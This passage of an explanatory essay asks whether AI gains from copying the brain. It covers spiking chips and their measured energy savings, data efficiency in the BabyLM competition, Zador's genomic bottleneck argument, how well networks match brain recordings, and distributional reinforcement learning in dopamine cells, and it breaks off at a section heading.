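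With every rate set to 1, this network solved 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. A single rate of 1/7 raised the score on new puzzles to 81.9%, and a spread of rates raised it to 91.2%. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers prevent memorisation because a result must persist for a while before it can affect the answer. This controlled result favours multiple timescales, although it rests on two training runs per version and one kind of puzzle. The network also needs no second module, and engineers had built recurrent networks with several timescales long before HRM.

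Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed HRM, have since made a stronger case for it in *HRM-Text* (2026). They trained a language model with a billion weights for about $1,500, and report that it competes with models two to seven times its size that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. An ordinary transformer trained in the usual way scored 40.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Training it to predict only the answers, and letting it read each question as a whole, raised the score to 53.2%. Switching to the HRM architecture, with the same amount of computation, raised it to 60.7%. The training method therefore contributed more of the improvement than the architecture did.

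On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%, while two other designs that reuse their layers scored 76.2% and 79.9%. This is better evidence for the two-module design than the 2025 paper offered. The comparison comes from the company that developed HRM, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable. If the result holds up, separate modules may help with language even though they add little on puzzles.

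### Units that send pulses

A spiking network imitates the brain at a lower level, that of the signal a neuron sends. In the most common version, each unit has a voltage that leaks away over time. Suppose the voltage loses 10% at every step and then gains the unit's input, and the unit sends a pulse and resets to zero when the voltage reaches 1. With a steady input of 0.3, the voltage goes

0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03,

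so the unit fires on the fourth step and starts again. With an input of 0.2 it fires every seventh step. With an input of 0.09 it never fires, because the leak balances the input when the voltage reaches 0.9.

Pulses can save energy in two ways. When a unit is silent, the units it connects to have nothing to compute for that connection. When it fires, each receiving unit only adds a weight, whereas an ordinary network first multiplies the weight by the incoming number. On an older generation of chips, adding two 8-bit numbers took about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying and then adding took about 0.23. For a unit that fires on one step in ten, the arithmetic would take an average of about 0.003 picojoules per connection per step.

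That comparison overstates the savings from pulses if the network needs many steps to convey what an ordinary unit conveys in one. Eight pulses take 0.24 picojoules, slightly more than the multiplication they replace. Fetching the weight from memory for each pulse can use far more energy than the arithmetic, so neuromorphic chips keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. But ordinary networks also benefit from nearby memory, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the pulses from that of the chip's layout.

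Spiking networks are also hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the output. If a unit's voltage rises from 0.90 to 0.91 but stays below the firing threshold, the output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1. Most researchers get round this by treating the jump as a smooth slope when they compute the weight updates. Others train an ordinary network and then convert it to a spiking one. Both methods normally rely on backpropagation, so most successful spiking networks combine a brain-like signal with a learning rule that brains probably don't use.

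### What Intel's chips have saved

Intel introduced its research chip Loihi in 2017. It has 128 cores with their own memory and can simulate about 130,000 spiking neurons. Peter Blouw and colleagues at Applied Brain Research used Loihi and several conventional devices to run a network that detects a spoken phrase. They measured the energy each device used above its idle level. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per recording, compared with 1.5 for an Intel chip designed for small neural networks, 6.3 for an ordinary processor and 29.8 for a graphics chip. Accuracy was similar on all of them.

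Loihi's measured energy savings depend heavily on the baseline. It used about 110 times less energy than the graphics chip and five to six times less than the specialised chip. Each device also handled one recording at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip's capacity unused.

Intel's own 2021 review of the first three years of results, by Mike Davies and colleagues, found that ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from running on Loihi. The large savings came from networks that used recurrence, precise timing or very sparse activity, and the review found no general advantage for deep learning.

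In a later experiment, Svea Marie Meyer and colleagues ran a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network derived from the mathematics of control systems, on Intel's second-generation Loihi 2 and on a small Nvidia computer. In hardware measurements, Loihi 2 used a thousandth of the energy and responded 75 times faster when the data arrived one item at a time, but the Nvidia device did better when whole sequences were available in advance. The model draws little on neuroscience, and Loihi 2 can send numbers as well as plain pulses. The saving is therefore evidence for keeping memory close to computation and processing data as they arrive, but not evidence that intelligence benefits from spikes.

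Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to simulate 1.15 billion neurons, using up to 2,600 watts. Its brain-like signals are not enough to make it as efficient as a human brain. It uses roughly 10,000 times as much power per neuron, although Intel says it can run about 20 times faster.

### A language model with spikes

In September 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They made the smaller one by converting an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and training it further on about 150 billion tokens. It scored about 66% on MMLU, compared with 74% for the original.

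Reports of the release emphasised speed. The 7-billion-weight model began answering a million-token input 26.5 times sooner than the original would have, and the researchers estimated a speed-up of more than 100 times for 4 million tokens. Those gains come from replacing ordinary attention with forms that need less computation, including linear attention, which other laboratories use without spikes.

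The spikes were meant to save energy, but the saving has only been estimated. The researchers calculated that an average value would take 1.13 spikes, which comes to 0.034 picojoules at 0.03 picojoules per addition. Multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 picojoules, so the estimated saving is 97.7%. It falls to 85% against 8-bit numbers, which many companies already use to cut the cost of running their models. The calculation covers only arithmetic and leaves out the energy used to move data. The models ran on conventional graphics chips, which save almost no energy when a unit is silent. Confirming the saving would require running the model on a spiking chip, running an 8-bit version without spikes on a good conventional chip, and measuring the total energy each uses to produce the same text.

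Efficiency claims for brain-inspired systems in 2026 have often lacked evidence of what the brain-inspired design contributed. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, whose predecessor imitated the way connections between neurons strengthen. Pathway puts the model's running costs on ARC-AGI puzzles at as little as an eleventh of those of a leading OpenAI model. The two systems also differ in size, training and purpose, so the ratio can't show how much imitating neurons helped. In the Chinese newspaper report *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, 刘 (2026) describes a planning system from Graz University of Technology and its partners that borrows three ideas from research on the hippocampus, including a "cognitive map" of how things relate and the spontaneous generation of possible futures. The report gives no measurements to support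 its claim that the system uses far less energy than large language models. The system's designers present it as an alternative for particular uses, such as robots with limited power, and not as a replacement for language models.

Neuromorphic chips have shown measurable advantages in small devices that must respond immediately to a stream of data, but none of the leading general-purpose models is known to run on them.

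### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning should suit brain-inspired designs better, since animals learn throughout their lives and artificial networks tend to overwrite old knowledge. In November 2025, Elvin Hajizada and colleagues, including researchers at Intel, described a spiking network on Loihi 2 that learns to recognise new objects as it encounters them. The network stores typical examples, called prototypes. It assigns a new unit to an unfamiliar object, which the researchers compare to the growth of new neurons. Well-established prototypes become harder to change, as some synapses do.

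On a set of household objects filmed by a robot, the network was about as accurate as methods that store and rehearse old examples. Each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules on the chip. The best alternative took 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules on a small graphics processor, or about 5,600 times as much energy.

The comparison changed the learning method and the chip together. If the new method alone had cut energy use 40-fold on the graphics processor, the chip would account for a further factor of 140, but if the method alone had cut it 1,000-fold, the chip would account for a factor of less than six. Running both methods on both devices, where possible, would separate the two effects. The biological comparisons need a similar test, because an ordinary running average also becomes harder to change as it accumulates examples. The hundredth example moves the average by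 only a hundredth of the difference between them.

Google's Hope, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a better-matched baseline. Like HRM's designers, Hope's designers point out that the brain works and adapts at several frequencies, but they apply the idea to memory. Hope contains a series of small networks that update their weights at different rates as the model processes text. One might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand, so that recent details don't immediately overwrite older knowledge.

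Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and several rivals at the same size, 1.3 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged 57.2% on a group of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3% for a modern transformer and 56.8% for Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory as it reads. Hope adds a range of update rates, inspired by the brain's many frequencies, and a way for the model to modify its own learning rule. Together these additions account for only 0.4 points of its 4.9-point lead over the transformer. The tests also don't require a model to keep learning over a long period, which is where several speeds of memory should help most. A fairer trial would train Hope on a long series of subjects, then repeat the training with every part of its memory set to the same rate.

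## Why animals learn from less data, and whether machines should copy them

So far, the clearest benefit of brain-like hardware has been lower energy use in small devices. A stronger reason to think that brains have something machines lack is their data efficiency, meaning how little experience they need to reach a given level of skill. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that companies use to train a language model.

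### Counting the words

By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, was trained on 1.4 trillion words or parts of words. That is well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text.

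Most leading companies no longer disclose how much text they train their models on. Alibaba did in its 2025 technical report on Qwen3, which gives 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 27 trillion words. That is about 540,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, which is within the range that Flapping Airplanes gives for the human advantage in data efficiency.

The ratio is hard to interpret because the two learners end up knowing such different things. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, as well as subjects a five-year-old hasn't learned, such as law, chemistry and programming. A fairer comparison would hold the skill constant. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on at most 100 million words do about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights at identifying which of two sentences is grammatical.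 Machines evidently don't need trillions of words to learn basic grammar.

Children also take in much more than words. Yann LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is roughly the size of Qwen3's training text. Much of the visual data is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain most of the difference in language learning.

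Action and teaching may matter more. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, which is the kind of learning from experience that Sutton wants machines to do. Parents also point at things as they name them, and answer the child's questions. In pretraining, a model's outputs don't affect which examples it is trained on next.

These objections make the gap smaller and much less certain, but they don't remove it. A teenager can learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, and nobody learns to drive mainly from words.

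### What evolution may have learned already

Young animals may learn quickly because they don't start from nothing. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most of what animals do is innate, and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than AI researchers suppose. A spider is ready to hunt at birth and a colt walks within hours. Deer mice are better evidence because experimenters can separate inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind.

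Natural selection favours innate skill when the same problems recur in every generation. Suppose newborns of one species perform at 98% of adult ability, while those of another start at 50% and need a month of practice. If the adults are equally capable, more of the first species will survive that month and breed. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change faster than a species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local ones are.

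Innate structure and learning work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, and together these responses make up a map of the surroundings. The tendency to form this map is innate, but its content is learned and changes when the animal moves somewhere new.

If Zador is right, evolution did the slow part of the learning over hundreds of millions of years, and a machine that copied only the brain's learning rule would still need a lot of data. That is a problem for Byrnes, who hopes to copy the learning algorithm along with a few drives. Byrnes could reply that evolution can't have prepared anyone for driving or programming, yet people learn both. Zador grants that humans are an outlier and may spend more time learning than any other animal. Most of Zador's examples concern behaviour that AGI doesn't need, so they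 are only indirect evidence about how people learn skills that are new to the species.

### The genome is too small to list the connections

Whatever evolution learned has to fit into DNA. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming one of them as the target of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Doing so for 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each one of four possibilities and therefore worth 2 bits, so it can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list is too long by a factor of

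3.7 × 10¹⁵ / 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 600,000.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If every neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, each synapse would take about 13 bits to specify, but the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. Some animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and therefore about 91,000 possible connections, while its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

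A mammal's genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain. A very short rule can wire up a huge network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit a "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it is useful. A short rule has to capture something more general than a long list of connections, which could record arrangements that happened to suit one situation. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, as one would expect if a single set of rules served both.

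Zador adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so humans could have evolved a genome that holds more instructions. The lungfish is weak evidence for this, because most of its extra DNA is repetitive and probably carries few instructions.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks, using a three-step procedure (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

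1. Train an ordinary network on its task for a short time.
2. Train a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce the first network's weights. Its input is a pair of binary labels, one for each of two units, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
3. Give the ordinary network the weights that the genomic network produces, and return to step 1.

In the image experiments, they did this 500 times. They then used the genomic network to generate all the weights of a large network, which they tested before any further training. The table compares its accuracy with that of a fully trained network. A network with random weights would score 10% on either task.

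| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A network for the video game BeamRider that had been compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from its first game as a trained network. So a small set of rules can encode much of a trained network's skill.

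But the compressed networks didn't learn faster. On the photographs, they started at a higher accuracy and then improved just as an ordinary network does from that accuracy. The head start also didn't reduce the total training. On the digits, the procedure used 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or about 83 passes through the training set, while an ordinary network needed about 20. The procedure moved the slow learning to an earlier stage, much as Zador says evolution does.

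A head start would still be valuable if it carried over to new tasks, but Shuvaev and colleagues had mixed results. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. When they moved from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version helped as much as copying all the weights, while passing on 92 times fewer numbers. Using only the first layer, it reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying.

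The most encouraging result came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running. Ordinary training often led it to move in odd ways, such as sliding on its back. Networks generated after a mild 4.9-fold compression made it run normally, and they adapted much faster than directly copied networks when the experimenters increased gravity by 50%. The compression seems to have removed tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

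None of these ratios is close to 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because doubling the number of units adds only one bit to each label. Their method also passes learned weights straight back to the "genome", which makes it practical for engineers but a poor simulation of evolution, since animals can't do this.

### Pretraining as a machine's evolution

Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for the way engineers train networks, because training has to supply both what an animal inherits through evolution and what it learns during its life. Karpathy similarly describes pretraining as a "crappy evolution". On this view, it is a mistake to compare a language model's training text with the language a child encounters. A child's learning would correspond to what the trained model learns from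 its prompt, the text a user gives it.

By that measure, machines look very efficient. A model can use the word "wug" correctly after a single example, such as a prompt that defines it as a small blue bird. And a few trillion words of pretraining are not excessive compared with the experience of the countless animals that natural selection has acted on.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution breaks down because, as Patel pointed out to Karpathy, the two pass on different things. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, over 1,000 times as much as the human genome can hold. Evolution can't pass on a vocabulary, so a child has to learn every word of English after birth, while a model learns them all in pretraining, before anyone prompts it. For language, then, most pretraining corresponds to the learning a child does within a lifetime, from far fewer words.

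Language models must train on a lot of text before they can learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this form only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 75 times what a five-year-old has heard. They looked into using prompts to test models trained on child-sized data and concluded that such models don't learn from prompts reliably.

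Prompts may also be a poor substitute for schooling. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to cover only what American children learn by the end of fifth grade. Examples in the prompt improved performance on material within that curriculum but barely helped with anything beyond it. Larger models and further training with rewards didn't help much with the more advanced material either, whereas a child who has finished fifth grade can go on to sixth.

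These models are small by current standards, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models can learn much more than this in a single session. But Sutton's complaint about fixed weights still applies to whatever a model learns from its prompt. The evolutionary reading is a fair reason not to treat a network with random weights as the equivalent of a newborn, but it doesn't explain why pretraining needs so many words.

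### Training on a child's ration of text

The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, tests the gap directly by limiting how much text a model can learn from. Under the rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can use other text.

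Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model sees, counting repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger, which usually allows ten passes through the data. They introduced the limit because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and because extra passes had favoured teams with more computing power.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answer close to 90% of the time. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, the 2024 winner GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

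Those scores are impressive for so little text, but they overstate how close the models are to children. Linguists are most interested in constructions that children master despite rarely hearing them, because Noam Chomsky argued that only innate knowledge of grammar could explain this. On a benchmark of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and models trained on up to 50 million hardly beat chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument.

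Progress since 2024 has been slow. Among models trained on 100 million words, the winner of the 2025 prize for language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 reached by GPT-BERT, a baseline the organisers had retrained under the new limit. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3.

The 2026 competition added new tests, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that on September 8, the top public entry in the 10-million-word track averaged 42.25 across seven language tests and two comparisons with human behaviour. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists the organisers' simple GPT-2 baseline at 37.38. The leading entries scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, so part of GPT-BERT's 81% in 2024 may have come from making many more passes over its text.

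### Where the winning methods came from

Imitating children's experience has not reliably helped language models learn from less data, which suggests that this experience is not the main reason children need so little. The most popular approach, curriculum learning, starts with simple sentences and moves on to complex ones, roughly as speech to children does. When researchers choose the order by hand, the results don't improve consistently. Letting the model's errors or progress determine the order has a larger effect, but that has little to do with how parents talk to children.

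Speech to children doesn't seem to be especially useful for training these models either. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Another study found an advantage for a more child-like mixture, so the evidence is inconsistent. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech to children.

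Training models on images or conversation has been similarly disappointing. Gul and colleagues say that no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. In 2025, teacher feedback did improve slightly on the interactive baseline, from 37.3 to 37.6. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development is enough by itself.

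The winning methods came mostly from engineering. GPT-BERT combines two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. A later winner more often hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Another used diffusion, as image generators do. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a modified transformer that beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests in the 100-million-word track.

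An AI system at Zhejiang University called Qiushi Engine developed the top entry of September 2026, doing the literature research, experiments and analysis itself. It trained the model on short restatements of passages as well as the original text. It also hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from further back. For example, if a passage says someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model that relies on familiar word pairs may still predict that the key is in the drawer.

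The competition's data limit is also less strict than it seems. Text that a larger model writes for the entrant's model counts toward the limit, but the text that the larger model learned from does not. A third of the training mixture for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, came from Cosmopedia, a collection of lessons and stories written by a language model. GPT-BERT may therefore have benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

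These results are evidence against training a transformer on child-like data, but much weaker evidence against building a learner that resembles a child, because almost every entry was a transformer trained by backpropagation. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may have different inductive biases, or respond to things that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking. One recent result is more favourable to child-like data. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* that a network trained on audio recordings of infants' surroundings over their first thousand days learned words at the same pace as real children. Learning words at that pace is a narrower achievement than learning to speak, but it suggests that sound recordings may be a better test of child-like learning than transcripts.

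### What would show that brains have a better method

A company with trillions of words to train on has little need to copy the way a child learns language. It would gain more from data efficiency where examples are scarce, as in robotics or learning a new job. A brain-derived method would have to be shown to work both where data is plentiful and where it is scarce to count as a general advance.

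Researchers could start by training a brain-derived method and the best ordinary transformer on 10 million words, with equal computation and tuning effort. They would then repeat the comparison at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words, using larger models each time, and measure how much more text the transformer needs to match the method. If it needs ten times as much at 10 million words but only 10% more at 10 billion, a company with plenty of text could ignore the method. Neither model could train on text written by larger models. Researchers should also check that the advantage disappears when they remove the brain-derived part.

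A separate experiment could test whether the advantage comes from the learning rule or from what evolution supplied beforehand. Researchers could use many languages to develop a set of starting rules small enough to fit in a genome, then train the resulting network on 50 million words of an unrelated language. They would compare it with a network that used the same learning rule but started with random weights. If only the first network learned the language's rarer constructions, the result would strongly support Zador's explanation and give engineers more reason to search for good starting points than to replace backpropagation.

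## Do brains and machines arrive at the same solutions on their own?

If engineers who ignore biology keep arriving at brain-like solutions, each side of the debate can use that fact. People who take the brain as a guide can say that evolution found good answers. Advocates of scale can say that nobody needed to copy the brain to find them, and theorists can say that the problem has few good solutions. People who distrust evolved designs would have to admit that at least some of the brain's design is less accidental than the route of a giraffe's laryngeal nerve.

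In *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*, Collins raises the possibility that AI and human minds "have converged on the same approach to solving problems". Whether they have depends on what counts as the same approach, and therefore on how researchers measure similarity.

### How researchers score a match

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers can't compare units with neurons one by one. They usually do the following instead.

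1. Show an animal or a person a set of images and record how strongly a neuron, or a small patch of brain, responds to each. Run the same images through the network and save the activity of one layer.
2. For some of the images, find the weighted sum of the layer's activity that comes closest to the recorded responses.
3. Use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
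4. Divide the result by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

In step 2, a computer chooses the weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

Σ (*y* − *w*·*z* − *b*)² + α‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is the brain's response to an image and *z* is the layer's activity. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with thousands of units could fit almost any set of recordings by chance. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) used 80% of the data for fitting and 20% for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits.

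Step 4 is necessary because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same image. If noise limits the best possible correlation to 0.5 and a network reaches 0.4, its score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Some papers square the correlations to get a share of the variance. The same network then explains 16% of the variance out of a possible 25%, for a score of 64%.

A high score shows that a layer contains the information a brain area carries, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The two systems could still compute that information in different ways. Bubble sort and quicksort, for example, return identical lists by different procedures, so comparing their outputs would give a perfect score.

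A network may predict a neuron's activity without representing what the neuron responds to. Suppose that every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass. A layer that registers only the colour green would predict the activity of a neuron that responds to animals, and would still do so on new images if those animals stood on grass too. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* warns that large models capture so many aspects of their input that a single score can mislead.

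Scores can also fail to separate good networks from bad ones. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report that the best image networks explained about 60% of the variance in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that helps recognise objects. Networks that were much worse at classifying images explained only 5% less. In brain scans, trained networks and networks with random weights differed by only about 5% to 10% for most visual areas.

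### Image networks and the visual system

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. For several years, networks that were better at recognition also predicted the neurons' responses better, which suggested that engineers were approaching the brain's solution without trying to.

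That trend has ended. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) finds that the match to IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variance. More accurate networks have matched it less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, predicts IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

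Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of an image they found most useful for recognising an object. The most accurate networks increasingly rely on other features, such as background textures and even labels in the picture. These features can help a network score highly on ImageNet.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They compared over 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Their results roughly follow

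*S* = *E* − *A* × *X*^(−α),

where *S* is the match to the brain and *X* is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation. As *X* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and *S* levels off at *E*. The two studies tested different collections of networks, which may explain why only one saw a fall. Neither gives any reason to expect that more scale alone will close the gap.

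*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that larger networks made choices increasingly like those of primates, even after their match to primate neural activity had levelled off. A network can evidently become more brain-like at Marr's computational level while its internal activity stays as different from the brain's as before.

Gokce and colleagues also found that a network's design mattered most when the network had little training. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual system, matched the brain well after very few images. As with convolution, its built-in structure partly substituted for data. Vision transformers started far behind, but the gap narrowed with more training, and some overtook CORnet-S.

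The best evidence of real convergence comes from first comparing machines with one another. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 50 dimensions per network to summarise how 162 networks group images. One dimension might be how strongly an image belongs with animals or food. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in other networks. People could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. Networks with more shared dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Differences in architecture, training goal, training data and size did not explain why some dimensions were shared.

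The overlap is still limited. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) also describes Muzellec and Kar's finding that predicting a network's units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from the network, so the networks seem to contain a great deal that the neurons don't. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from the brain, so some of this extra content may consist of fragile features that a designer would want to remove.

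Researchers can make the test stricter by using a network to control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), by Prince, Wang and colleagues, used leading networks to design images that should drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. Networks that had predicted recorded activity equally well differed in how well they controlled the neurons. Many earlier ties between networks may therefore have occurred because the test was easy.

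### Language models and language areas

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading sentences or listening to stories. The best model, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in brain activity in two of the three datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word matched the brain better, but scores on other language tests had little relation to the match. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language areas may also be built for prediction.

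In the larger of those two datasets, the noise ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, so even a model that predicted all the explainable variation would account for only about 10% of the variation in the measured signal. Models with random weights also did fairly well.

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the same three datasets in 2024 and found a simpler explanation for much of the match. Brain signals change slowly, and if researchers assign moments to the fitting and test sets at random, most test moments fall just before or after one used for fitting. With this kind of split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain signals better than the language models did. In one dataset, the length and position of each sentence accounted for the success of untrained models.

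Later work supports a smaller but more believable resemblance between models and brains. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's match to the brain's language areas rises early in training, along with its grasp of grammar, then levels off while its knowledge and reasoning keep improving. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) compared models trained on speech with recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a podcast. Simple features of speech, such as its sounds and grammar, accounted for most of the match, but part of it reflected meaning, and that part grew with model size and the amount of context the model received.

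A clearer difference appears with sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study which suggests that language models organise the meanings of such sentences differently from people. A test made up of ordinary sentences could easily miss this, because the words alone usually make it clear who did what.

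Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, accepts that a match between a language model and the brain can narrow down hypotheses about how the brain processes language, but denies that it can identify the mechanism. This severely limits the match's usefulness to engineers, who can't learn from it what to build, especially since the language model already exists.

### Dopamine cells that disagree about the future

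Distributional reinforcement learning is a more persuasive case, because neuroscientists could test a specific prediction. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which has roots in research on animal conditioning, estimates the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built a program that instead learned the probability of each possible future reward. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DeepMind's original game-playing network.

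One way to learn a range is to use many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose an animal gets either 1 or 9 drops of juice, with equal probability. A predictor that adjusts equally to both kinds of surprise settles at the average, 5. An optimistic predictor that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises settles at the value *V* where

3 × (9 − *V*) = *V* − 1,

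which gives *V* = 7. A pessimistic one with the opposite bias settles at 3. Together, the three carry information about the spread of rewards that the average lacks.

If dopamine cells work this way, 6 drops should make a pessimistic cell fire more than usual and an optimistic one fire less. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues examined recordings from mice given one of seven amounts of juice at random. The cells did switch from firing less than usual to firing more at different amounts. Cells that responded relatively strongly to better-than-expected rewards also switched at larger amounts, as the theory requires. Random differences between cells could explain the first result, but would less easily explain the second.

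Two studies in *Nature* in 2025 strengthened the case. Adam Lowet and colleagues found that neurons in the mouse striatum, which receives dopamine signals, encode both the average reward and how much it varies. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganised the information about variability but left the information about the average intact. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine cells also differ in how they respond to delay, so as a group they can represent both how large a reward may be and when it may come.

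Here engineers developed the method first, for a practical reason, and biologists later found signs of the same computation in mice. That discovery gave engineers more confidence in the method, but DeepMind had already shown that it worked in games.

### A shared shortage of wiring

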